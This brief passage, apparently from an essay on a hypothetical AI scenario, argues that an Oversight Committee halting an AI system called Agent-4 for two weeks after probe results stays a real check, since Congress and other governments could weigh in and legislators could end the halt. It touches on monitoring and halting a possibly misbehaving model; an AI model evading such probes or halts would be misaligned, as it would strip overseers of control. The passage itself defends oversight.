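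Later judgment is a real check when people can still act on it. If the Oversight Committee halted Agent-4 for two weeks, it could publish the probe results and let Congress hear from other governments before deciding whether to extend the halt. Legislators who thought the committee had panicked could vote to end the halt before OpenBrain lost its lead.
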